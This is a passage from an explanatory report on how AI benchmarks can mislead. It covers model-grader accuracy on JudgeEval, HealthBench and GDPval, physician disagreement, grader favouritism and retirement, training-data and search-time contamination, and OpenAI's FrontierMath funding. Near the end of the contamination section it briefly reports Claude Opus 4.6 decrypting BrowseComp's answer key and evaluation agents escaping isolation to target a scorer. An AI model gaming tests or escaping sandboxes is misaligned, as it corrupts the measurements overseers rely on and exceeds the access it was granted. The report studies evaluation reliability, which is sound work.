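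Starace and colleagues built a separate test for such judges, called JudgeEval. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some of the replications are new code and others are altered versions of the original authors' code. People graded every leaf by hand, and their grades serve as the correct answers. The table gives each judge's F1 score, overall and by type of leaf, with the average cost of grading one paper:

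| Judge | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |

PaperBench chose o3-mini as its grader because it did almost as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Its F1 score of 0.83 is an average over papers, so it is not directly comparable with HealthBench's macro F1.

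The overall figure overstates the judge's reliability in practice, because the judge is least reliable on Code Development leaves, which produced at least four-fifths of o1's PaperBench score. A PaperBench score therefore depends mostly on verdicts closer to the 0.72 end of the range. The judge does much better on Result Match leaves, where it can compare a number in the output with a number in the paper, which is another reason to trust those results more than the overall score.

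JudgeEval is also small. It has many leaves, but those in one submission all concern the same code, so a single misreading can produce dozens of wrong verdicts. It treats the human grades as perfect and does not report how often experts agree, so it is hard to tell how far above 0.83 a judge could score. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same submission. They leave for later work whether an agent could write a submission that fools the judge.

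### HealthBench's 60,896 judgments

HealthBench has by far the largest of these checks. Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply in one conversation, judged on one criterion. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and none by more than five. OpenAI uses these judgments to support its claim that GPT-4.1, the grader, agrees with physicians as well as they agree with one another. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 on them.

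In October 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues independently repeated the check in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) because they wanted to use GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, on HealthBench questions. On a random sample of 3,000 of the physicians' judgments, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. With a sample that size, the gap of 0.026 is suggestive but could be chance. The sample came from the original labels, so the rerun confirms OpenAI's arithmetic and the grader's stability, but it does not test GPT-4.1 on new replies or against new physicians.

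The check also covers only a small part of what the grader does. All 60,896 judgments concern 34 consensus criteria, which describe general behaviour and recur across many conversations. Most of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria apply to only one conversation each. One awards seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. A concrete statement like that may be easier for a model to check than whether a reply expressed the right amount of doubt, or the model may do worse on criteria that require specialist knowledge. The consensus labels can't be used to test either possibility. Agnoli and colleagues nonetheless went on to use the grader for 41,180 criteria, including those specific to one question, because their own coders had no clinical training.

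### GDPval's human graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work that employers pay for, with human judgment as the main measure and a model grader as a cheaper substitute. It covers 44 well-paid occupations in which people work mostly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

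For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and people. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the human ones.

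The experts could sometimes have guessed which deliverables came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not edit the writing. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have scored such work higher or lower.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The paper describes the gap as only 5 points, but both figures are again raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. If ties are rare, two graders tossing coins would agree about half the time. On that assumption, the experts beat chance by 21 points and the model by 16, so the model's agreement above chance is about three-quarters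 of the experts'.

Some of what the experts cared about is also hard for a model to detect. GPT-5 lost to the human deliverable mostly because of formatting errors, and over half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. A prompt that included an instruction to convert its files into images and inspect them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five points. A grader that read only the text would have missed much of that improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human comparison and say their model grader is not a full substitute for experts. Because of the grader's limitations, the automated grading OpenAI offered to the public did not cover all 220 tasks.

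### Where the physicians disagree

OpenAI defends HealthBench's grader by comparing it with physicians, so the strength of that defence depends on how well the physicians agreed with each other. They gave different verdicts on 22.5% of the cases, which a rough calculation shows is poor agreement. If two physicians had each answered "met" at random 77% of the time, they would have disagreed on 35% of the cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Physicians who read the replies disagreed only a little over a third less often than that.

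Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the disagreement by dividing up the variance in the labels. Differences in how strict physicians generally are account for 2.4%. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria much more often than others. The remaining 81.8% is tied to neither. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

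The labels would vary even if every physician agreed, because some replies meet a criterion and others don't. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore go too far in treating the whole 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment. Pairs of physicians disagree 22% of the time, so the variance within cases is half that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. About 60% of the variance therefore comes from physicians giving different answers about the same reply, and the other 40% or so comes from real differences between cases, including those due to the criterion.

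Very little predicts where physicians will disagree. Differences between medical specialties were too small to tell any two apart. A statistical model using features such as reply length and criterion wording predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and one using a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. Physicians often disagreed even on urgent matters, including in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals.

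The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked important context or used ambiguous wording. Uncertainty in the medical evidence had no measurable effect. Test writers could reduce disagreement by filling in the missing details, but missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variance. Filling in the details would also remove part of what HealthBench is meant to test, since a good reply often has to ask for them.

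### Agreeing as well as a physician

Matching the physicians' raw agreement with one another is weak evidence that a grader works well. Two physicians agree about 78% of the time, and a program that always answers "met" agrees with a physician 77% of the time. OpenAI avoided this problem by using macro F1, on which the program scores 0.44 and the physicians about 0.68.

Even on the better measure, physicians' agreement with one another isn't necessarily the highest score a grader could reach. Suppose every case has a right answer, and each physician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two physicians disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

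2e(1 − e) = 0.22

which gives an error rate of about 13%. A perfect grader would then agree with a physician 87% of the time and have a macro F1 of about 0.79. GPT-4.1, at 0.709, would be about as error-prone as a single physician, with plenty of room to improve.

Physicians might instead be unanimous on 56% of cases and evenly divided on the rest, because those cases have no right answer. Two physicians would again disagree 22% of the time, but no grader could agree with them more than 78% of the time, and GPT-4.1 would be close to that limit. Most cases have labels from only two physicians, which is hardly enough to tell these possibilities apart. Asking ten physicians about each of a few hundred cases would help more than collecting another 60,000 judgments in pairs, because it would show whether a grader had contradicted nine physicians out of ten, which is a mistake, or sided with five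 of them, which may not be.

### Errors that don't average out

An agreement rate also hides what kind of mistakes a grader makes. Let p be the share of criteria that a model's replies really meet. If the grader passes a share h of the criteria that are met and a share f of those that aren't, the model's measured score is

hp + f(1 − p)

When h and f are the same for every model, the grader multiplies the gap between two models by h − f but keeps their order the same. The last grader in the first table has h = 0.87 and f = 0.46. If one model truly meets 70% of the criteria and another meets 60%, this grader scores them at about 75% and 71%, which preserves their order but reduces the gap from ten points to about four.

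The grader can rank models wrongly when f differs between them. Suppose the weaker model writes in a confident, well-organised style, and the grader passes 70% of that model's failures instead of 46%. The weaker model's measured score rises to 80%, above the better model's. Adding test items won't help, because the grader makes the same mistake each time. A meta-evaluation that pools replies from many models could miss the problem if it included few from the weaker model.

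The 186 physicians who provided HealthBench's judgments make mistakes too. But the small effect of individual strictness suggests that their differences largely cancel out in an average, whereas a single model grader's tendencies affect every reply it grades.

Agnoli and colleagues found a consistent error in another automated tool they used, which checks whether a cited web page supports a statement. The tool agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the coders found support and the tool did not. This let them correct for the tool's strictness and estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. The same correction is possible for a model grader if someone has measured h and f separately for each model under test, but not from a single macro F1.

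### Favouritism and changes in ranking

A model grader may score replies too highly when they resemble its own. This matters for OpenAI's benchmarks because they use OpenAI models to grade replies that often come from other OpenAI models.

GDPval shows a hint of the problem. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of unsigned notes on the paper, reports that OpenAI built the automated grader on GPT-5, and that it agreed less with the human experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models, which the notes call self-bias. The notes also report that both the grader and the human experts agreed most about weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a person's. Agreement could therefore fall for strong OpenAI models because the comparisons are close. Showing favouritism would require evidence that the grader preferred OpenAI's work more often than the experts did.

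Dixit and Hosseini's scores for HealthBench Professional also allow a small test of whether graders favour their own family, because the two graders, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash, each marked their own replies as well as other models'. Qwen scored lower with itself as the grader (45.6) than with GLM (48.2). The two GLM models scored 0.9 and 0.1 points higher with GLM as the grader than with Qwen, but the three models related to neither grader gained more, 1.6 points on average. On this evidence, neither grader favoured its own family, though the test covered only six models and neither grader came from OpenAI.

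Some benchmark designers try to avoid the problem by using two graders. For their Chinese medical benchmark, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the main grader and trained a second, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. They tested the second grader on 82,500 verdicts about replies from 11 models that were not used in its training, which is a good test of whether its grading carries over to unfamiliar models. They kept GPT-5.1 as the main grader partly because it is stricter and had no exposure to the benchmark's labels. However, GPT-5.1 also graded the closely related GPT-5.2, so the second grader is a useful check on that result.

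Changing the grader often changes scores considerably but has rarely changed the order of models that are far apart. Inspect Evals' smaller rerun of HealthBench, with GPT-4o mini as the grader, cut o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 25 points to 12, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored between them. In Dixit and Hosseini's comparison, the two models that swapped places were within two points of each other under both graders. A ten-point lead on HealthBench is therefore probably real, but a two-point lead may depend on which model did the grading.

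GPT-4o mini is also an OpenAI model, so that rerun can't show whether GPT-4.1 scores OpenAI's models too high. Testing this would require regrading the full benchmark with strong graders from several developers and comparing each grader's verdicts with those of physicians on the same replies.

### Retired graders

A published score also depends on a particular version of the grader, and outsiders can use OpenAI's closed models only as long as OpenAI offers them. OpenAI gives notice of shutdowns and recommends a replacement for each model. These are the dates for the graders in its benchmarks and in Inspect Evals' rerun:

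| Use | Grader | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, judging | o3-mini | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PaperBench, reading the verdict | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| FrontierScience | GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| HealthBench in Inspect Evals | GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

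The shutdown date for o3-mini comes from a schedule OpenAI published in advance. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns, so the shutdown probably went ahead as planned. The same schedule covered o1, the only judge that beat o3-mini on JudgeEval. GPT-4.1 has lasted longer. OpenAI (2026) removed it from ChatGPT in February but left it available to developers, so Agnoli and colleagues could still use it. They ran their check about three months before the model's final shutdown date. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after it shuts down, but this is unlikely to help an academic group that wants to repeat one test.

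OpenAI recommends these replacements for general use, which doesn't mean that they grade as the old models did. GPT-4.1 answers without a separate reasoning phase, whereas OpenAI's *Changelog* describes GPT-6 Luna as a reasoning model. Luna might well be a better grader, but if it were stricter, a new model graded by Luna could score below an old one graded by GPT-4.1 even though the new model's replies were better. Testers also have less control over some newer models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't accept a custom temperature, the setting that testers often lower to make a model's verdicts more repeatable.

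The choice of replacement also affects the cost. PaperBench's judge reads about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper and writes about two million. At the prices in OpenAI's changelog, before discounts, this would cost about $240 with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $6 with GPT-6 Luna, compared with $66 for o3-mini. Many testers will be tempted to use the cheaper model, so different groups may soon report scores from different judges.

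OpenAI no longer updates the simple-evals library for new models, so anyone who reruns HealthBench from its code will also have to manage the change themselves.

The human labels will still be usable after the graders are retired, so a tester can run a new judge on JudgeEval's five papers, or a new HealthBench grader on the physicians' judgments, and compare its F1 with the published figure. This shows whether the new grader is about as accurate as the old one, but not whether it is stricter or more lenient towards particular models. To find that out, the tester has to grade the same saved replies with both graders, which is possible for HealthBench until GPT-4.1 shuts down and probably no longer possible for PaperBench. A grader with downloadable weights, such as the Qwen3-8B model on which Zheng and colleagues built theirs, avoids this problem because anyone who saves a copy of the exact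 version can keep running it.

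## What happens once questions and answers are public

Once OpenAI publishes a test's questions and answers, the test can become less useful even if its grader never changes. A later model may encounter the questions and answers in training or during the test, and its score can then rise without any improvement in the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Four ways a public test loses value

The most direct way is through training data. AI developers train their models on text from the web, so a test that someone posts on GitHub or quotes in a forum can end up in the next model. Suppose a model would score s without any exposure, a share x of the questions has leaked, and the model remembers the answers to a share r of those. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, its score rises by

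x × r × (1 − s)

If 20% of the questions have leaked and a model has memorized half of those answers, a model that would otherwise score 50% gains 5 points. One that would otherwise score 90% gains only 1 point, because it would have got most of those questions right anyway. Rewording a leaked question offers little protection. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level, and filters that search for matching text miss such questions.

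A test's source material may be in the training data before anyone writes the test. Every SWE-bench task comes from a public pull request, so the fix is also in the project's own code. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. They found that The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, contained more than 85% of the source repositories, and that more than half of the fixes were still present in later versions of the code. Training on this code raises a score as a leaked question would, and keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent it. The advantage is also harder to call unfair, since a programmer who knows Django's code well is better at fixing it.

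An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test, so a question meant to require research becomes a lookup. Two testers can therefore get different scores from the same model if only one of them blocks the sites that contain the answers.

Finally, developers can tune a model to a test without training it on the questions, for example by testing several versions and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions would each solve 80% of tasks like those in a 500-task benchmark. The standard error is 1.8 points, so if their scores varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 2.7 points above 80% by luck. This lucky gain would be smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to fail the same tasks.

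Developers can also train a model on many tasks of the same kind, and part of the gain may be a real improvement. To find out how much, Angulo and colleagues suggest changing details such as names and numbers while keeping the required skill the same, then checking whether the score holds. They cite research in which models did well on newly written word problems but often failed when such details were changed.

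### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were among the first signs of contamination that OpenAI saw in its own models. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have gained a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information from Django's release notes. This information helped the model meet the unstated requirement, but it is knowledge of the source material rather than the benchmark itself, since any Django programmer might have read the same notes.

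To see how widespread the contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to get the model to reveal details that GPT-5 had not supplied, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model labelled how much new task-specific information each reply contained and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong examples it published.

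All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash Preview received only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It returned the corrected validation rule and the exact line numbers of the change. The ID gives no clue to the bug, so the model must have remembered it.
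- GPT-5.2-Chat received the ID of another Django task and part of its description, about an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. It gave the exact condition used in the fix, which also covers a missing password. A good programmer could have guessed some of this, but the hint did not mention the password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed. Those lines were in the old code, and the question had already described the change. The reply shows that the model remembered Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.

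OpenAI chose models that don't use a separate reasoning phase and acknowledges that these models probably differ in capability. The probe therefore can't show which company's model had the most exposure. OpenAI also didn't publish how many tasks were at each level of contamination.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. Every model they tested showed some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

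The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it may have been able to work out. The earlier *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it. Naming the right file is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised a task, and the 18% figure is a better guide.

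### How many points contamination added

OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. Its probe can't establish this, because a model may have memorized a fix that it could easily have written unaided. OpenAI also says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they saw in training, but it gives no figures. Such a correlation could also arise because famous bugs are both easier to memorize and easier to solve.

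The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. This is a rough limit for one part of the effect. OpenAI gives evidence of recall for only one of the tasks.

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate the whole effect. They treated a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so a "clean" task is usually one whose fix programmers later removed or rewrote. Of the 500 tasks, 174 were clean for eight of the ten best systems on the public leaderboard in October 2025, and 149 were clean for the other two, which used GPT-5. All ten scored 4.1 to 8.3 points lower on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark.

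However, the clean tasks were also harder. Tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours make up 14.4% of the 174 clean tasks, but only 8.4% of the full benchmark. To adjust for this, we can calculate each system's expected score on the clean tasks from its success rate at each level of difficulty. The top system scored 78.8% on the full benchmark and 74.7% on the clean tasks. Its expected score was 76.3%, so difficulty leaves 1.6 points of the drop unexplained. The system with the largest drop went from 70.4% to 62.1%. Its expected score was 67.3%, which leaves about five points unexplained.

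Even a five-point difference could be chance, because the standard error on 174 tasks is about 3.5 points. The systems mostly faced the same clean tasks, so their agreement is little extra evidence. Contamination could have added between zero and several points to these scores, but it can't account for most of them.

The trend that Wu and colleagues found also runs against OpenAI's conclusion. The relative drop in scores on clean tasks shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025, whereas one would expect it to grow if newer scores depended more and more on memory. Part of the decrease may be because harder tasks lower a weak model's score more, and the data end before the release of the models that OpenAI probed. Exposure did not guarantee success either. In 30 tasks that the leading systems failed despite probable exposure to the fix, the most common problem was failing to find the faulty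 code.

Chen and colleagues instead disguised the code. They renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it without changing what it did, and reworded the bug reports. The bugs and the standard for a correct fix stayed the same.

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Disguised tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
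| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure) | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports made little difference. These drops probably reflect familiarity with a project more than memory of the answers. Someone who had worked with Django for years would also be slower if every class had a new name. In one Django task, the agent found the same fix but took 217 steps instead of 37.

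Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made tasks harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after the model's release. It solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty, but it is not conclusive, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

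### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents came across answers on the web while taking six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch found an explicit answer to 24% of the questions. On the other five, the share ranged from about 1% to 8%.

The agent got about 95% of the exposed MedMCQA questions right, compared with 84% of the questions for which it had found only links to sites that might host the benchmark. If the two groups were equally hard, the exposed answers raised its overall score by about 2.5 points. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues report across the six benchmarks is 4%.

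Agents also differ in how often they come across published answers. In a sample of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers to only about 3% of the full MedQA set.

BrowseComp has had the same problem. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. In an update to the model's system card, Anthropic reported that an improved check had flagged 11 unintended solutions, of any kind, in its multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent run, the improved check caught three cases that the original had missed, so testers can't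 assume that a check finds every case.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and got into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the agents had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they were targeting the scorer. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safety settings for this evaluation, and a single incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

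### Defences and their limits

A canary string is a unique marker in a test's files that lets developers filter them out of training data. It works only if developers filter for it and every copy keeps the marker. Someone who quotes a question in a forum or translates it will probably leave the marker out. A canary string also doesn't cover the material a test was built from, so a marker in SWE-bench's files wouldn't keep the original fix in Django's repository out of training data.

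OpenAI encrypted BrowseComp's answers, which keeps readable copies out of ordinary web crawls. However, anyone who runs the test has to be able to read the answers, so encryption can't prevent deliberate access. It also stops helping once someone posts a readable copy.

Developers can look for signs of memorisation and leave the affected tasks out of their scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench. *Section 6*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model kept its lead over other models however strict the filter was. This suggests that memorised fixes don't explain the lead, although such a filter can miss remembered ideas, as can MLE-bench's plagiarism check.

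Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up answers. Epoch AI does this when it runs SWE-bench Verified, and also deletes each project's history after the bug report, because that history contains the human fix. Neither step affects what a model learned in training. When a test requires web browsing, testers can instead block known leaks or replace the web with a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does.

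New questions reduce contamination for a while. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three frontier models could reconstruct parts of a question, such as a wrong answer choice, that they could not have worked out from the rest. The models succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with those from existing benchmarks. But new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the 110 newer tasks, and those two scores alone don't show how much of the gap is due to contamination.

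A test's owner can also publish some of the questions and hold out the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions, it may have seen them. FrontierScience has 160 public questions and more than 540 private ones. For a model that scores around 50%, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than about nine points could be chance even if both sets are equally hard. Angulo and colleagues argue that a held-out set protects only against direct leaks into training data. This is slightly overstated, since a held-out set also prevents an agent from looking up the questions online if nobody has posted them. But the questions can still come from public sources, and developers can still train on similar tasks.

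Readers often can't tell which of these defences a tester used. Angulo and colleagues had two people review system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, looking at the first capability score in each. Only 5% of the 38 documents in the final analysis fully described how the testers dealt with direct leaks, and none covered every kind of contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

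### Public tests age and private tests require trust

Outsiders could find the faults in SimpleQA and SWE-bench Verified only because they had the questions. If OpenAI had kept SimpleQA private, it would probably have stayed free of contamination for longer, but many of its wrong reference answers might have gone unnoticed. With a private test, readers have to trust the owner about the quality of the questions as well as the scores.

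In February 2026, OpenAI moved towards the private end of this trade-off by calling for more "original, privately authored benchmarks". Its example was GDPval, for which professionals wrote the tasks. The statement did not call for keeping such benchmarks private, and private authorship keeps answers out of training data only until someone publishes them. OpenAI had also paid people to write SimpleQA and HealthBench, and then released both.

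In the meantime, OpenAI recommended the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI reports that frontier models then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on those tasks in eight months. Better models, weak tests and copied fixes could all have contributed to the rise. By July OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation.

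OpenAI has since kept most of GeneBench-Pro and all of LifeVal private, but released MentalHealthBench openly. MentalHealthBench's synthetic conversations were not on the web before the release, but future models can now train on them.

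## Conflicts of interest when a developer writes or funds the tests it reports

A company that sells a model benefits when the model does well on a test, so readers have reason to be careful when the same company wrote, funded or ran the test. This interest can affect results even if nobody falsifies a score, because building and running a test involves many defensible choices, and some of them favor one company's models over another's.

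### Where an interest can act

The table separates seven decisions and gives an example of each from tests that OpenAI wrote, funded or reported.

| Decision | How it can affect a comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The test can match the work a product was built for | HealthBench Professional came out with ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| Which items to keep | A filter based on one model's failures makes the test harder for that model than for others | SimpleQA, BrowseComp, FrontierScience |
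| Who grades | A model grader may prefer replies like its own | GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench |
| Who sees the answers early | One developer can train or tune on them | FrontierMath |
| Scaffold and effort | More computation or better-suited prompts raise a score | The two PaperBench scaffolds |
| Which results to publish | Readers see only the favourable runs, subsets or tests | SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of 500 tasks |
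| When to retire a test | A company can drop a test on which it trails | SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 |

A developer doesn't always benefit from a high score. OpenAI also used SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench under its Preparedness Framework, where strong results can lead to extra safeguards before a release. A company in a hurry to release a model would then benefit from testing it with a weak scaffold that lowered its score. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases as well as research progress.

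### How FrontierMath's funding came out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a whole number or a symbolic expression, and software checks the answer, which leaves little room for biased grading. The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had paid for the problems and who had seen them.

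Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. Many people concluded that no AI company would see the questions.

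On 20 December OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, but did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

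The rest came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that many contributors had not known about the funding, and believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known either. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

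The contract only partly explains the lack of disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published a few days later, acknowledged that Epoch had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but had told only some of them. Epoch did need permission to name OpenAI. It asked before the November announcement and got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

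This mattered to the contributors regardless of its effect on the scores, because they had no chance to decide whether to write problems for OpenAI to use in its own research. Several people who replied to the post argued that some mathematicians had probably seen the benchmark as a warning system for dangerous progress and would have refused.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which became Tiers 1–3 of the benchmark, and later paid for a harder set of 50 called Tier 4. Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Most other developers have only the 12 public samples, according to Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

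Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had of the private problems by then:

| Part | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Besiroglu's apology referred to a held-out set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, as though it already existed. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing one. In a later clarification, Epoch agreed with Glazer and added that OpenAI would receive the 50 held-out questions without the solutions.

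The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this was hardly a held-out set, since OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems just as Epoch could. He is right that withholding only the solutions gives weak protection against a company with a large budget, though he had no evidence that OpenAI had commissioned solutions. His objection still applies to the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, but not to the 20 in Tier 4, for which Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions.

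### Whether access raised the scores

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained a model on FrontierMath. Besiroglu said OpenAI and Epoch had a verbal agreement against it. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was legitimate, but added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had finished its own test.

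Outsiders can't verify these assurances, and a ban on training would still allow other uses. A laboratory can test dozens of small experimental models on a benchmark and keep the design that scores best, so the benchmark influences development even though its questions never enter the training data. McAleese's statement, taken literally, rules this out for o1 and o3, but the agreement that Besiroglu described mentions only training.

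The held-out problems offer a partial check on whether OpenAI's models learned from the solutions the company holds. If they did, the models should do better on the problems with those solutions than on the held-out ones. The figures below come from the GPT-5.4 post, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems that the model solved in at least one of two runs.

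| Model | Part | Solved where OpenAI has the solution | Solved where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
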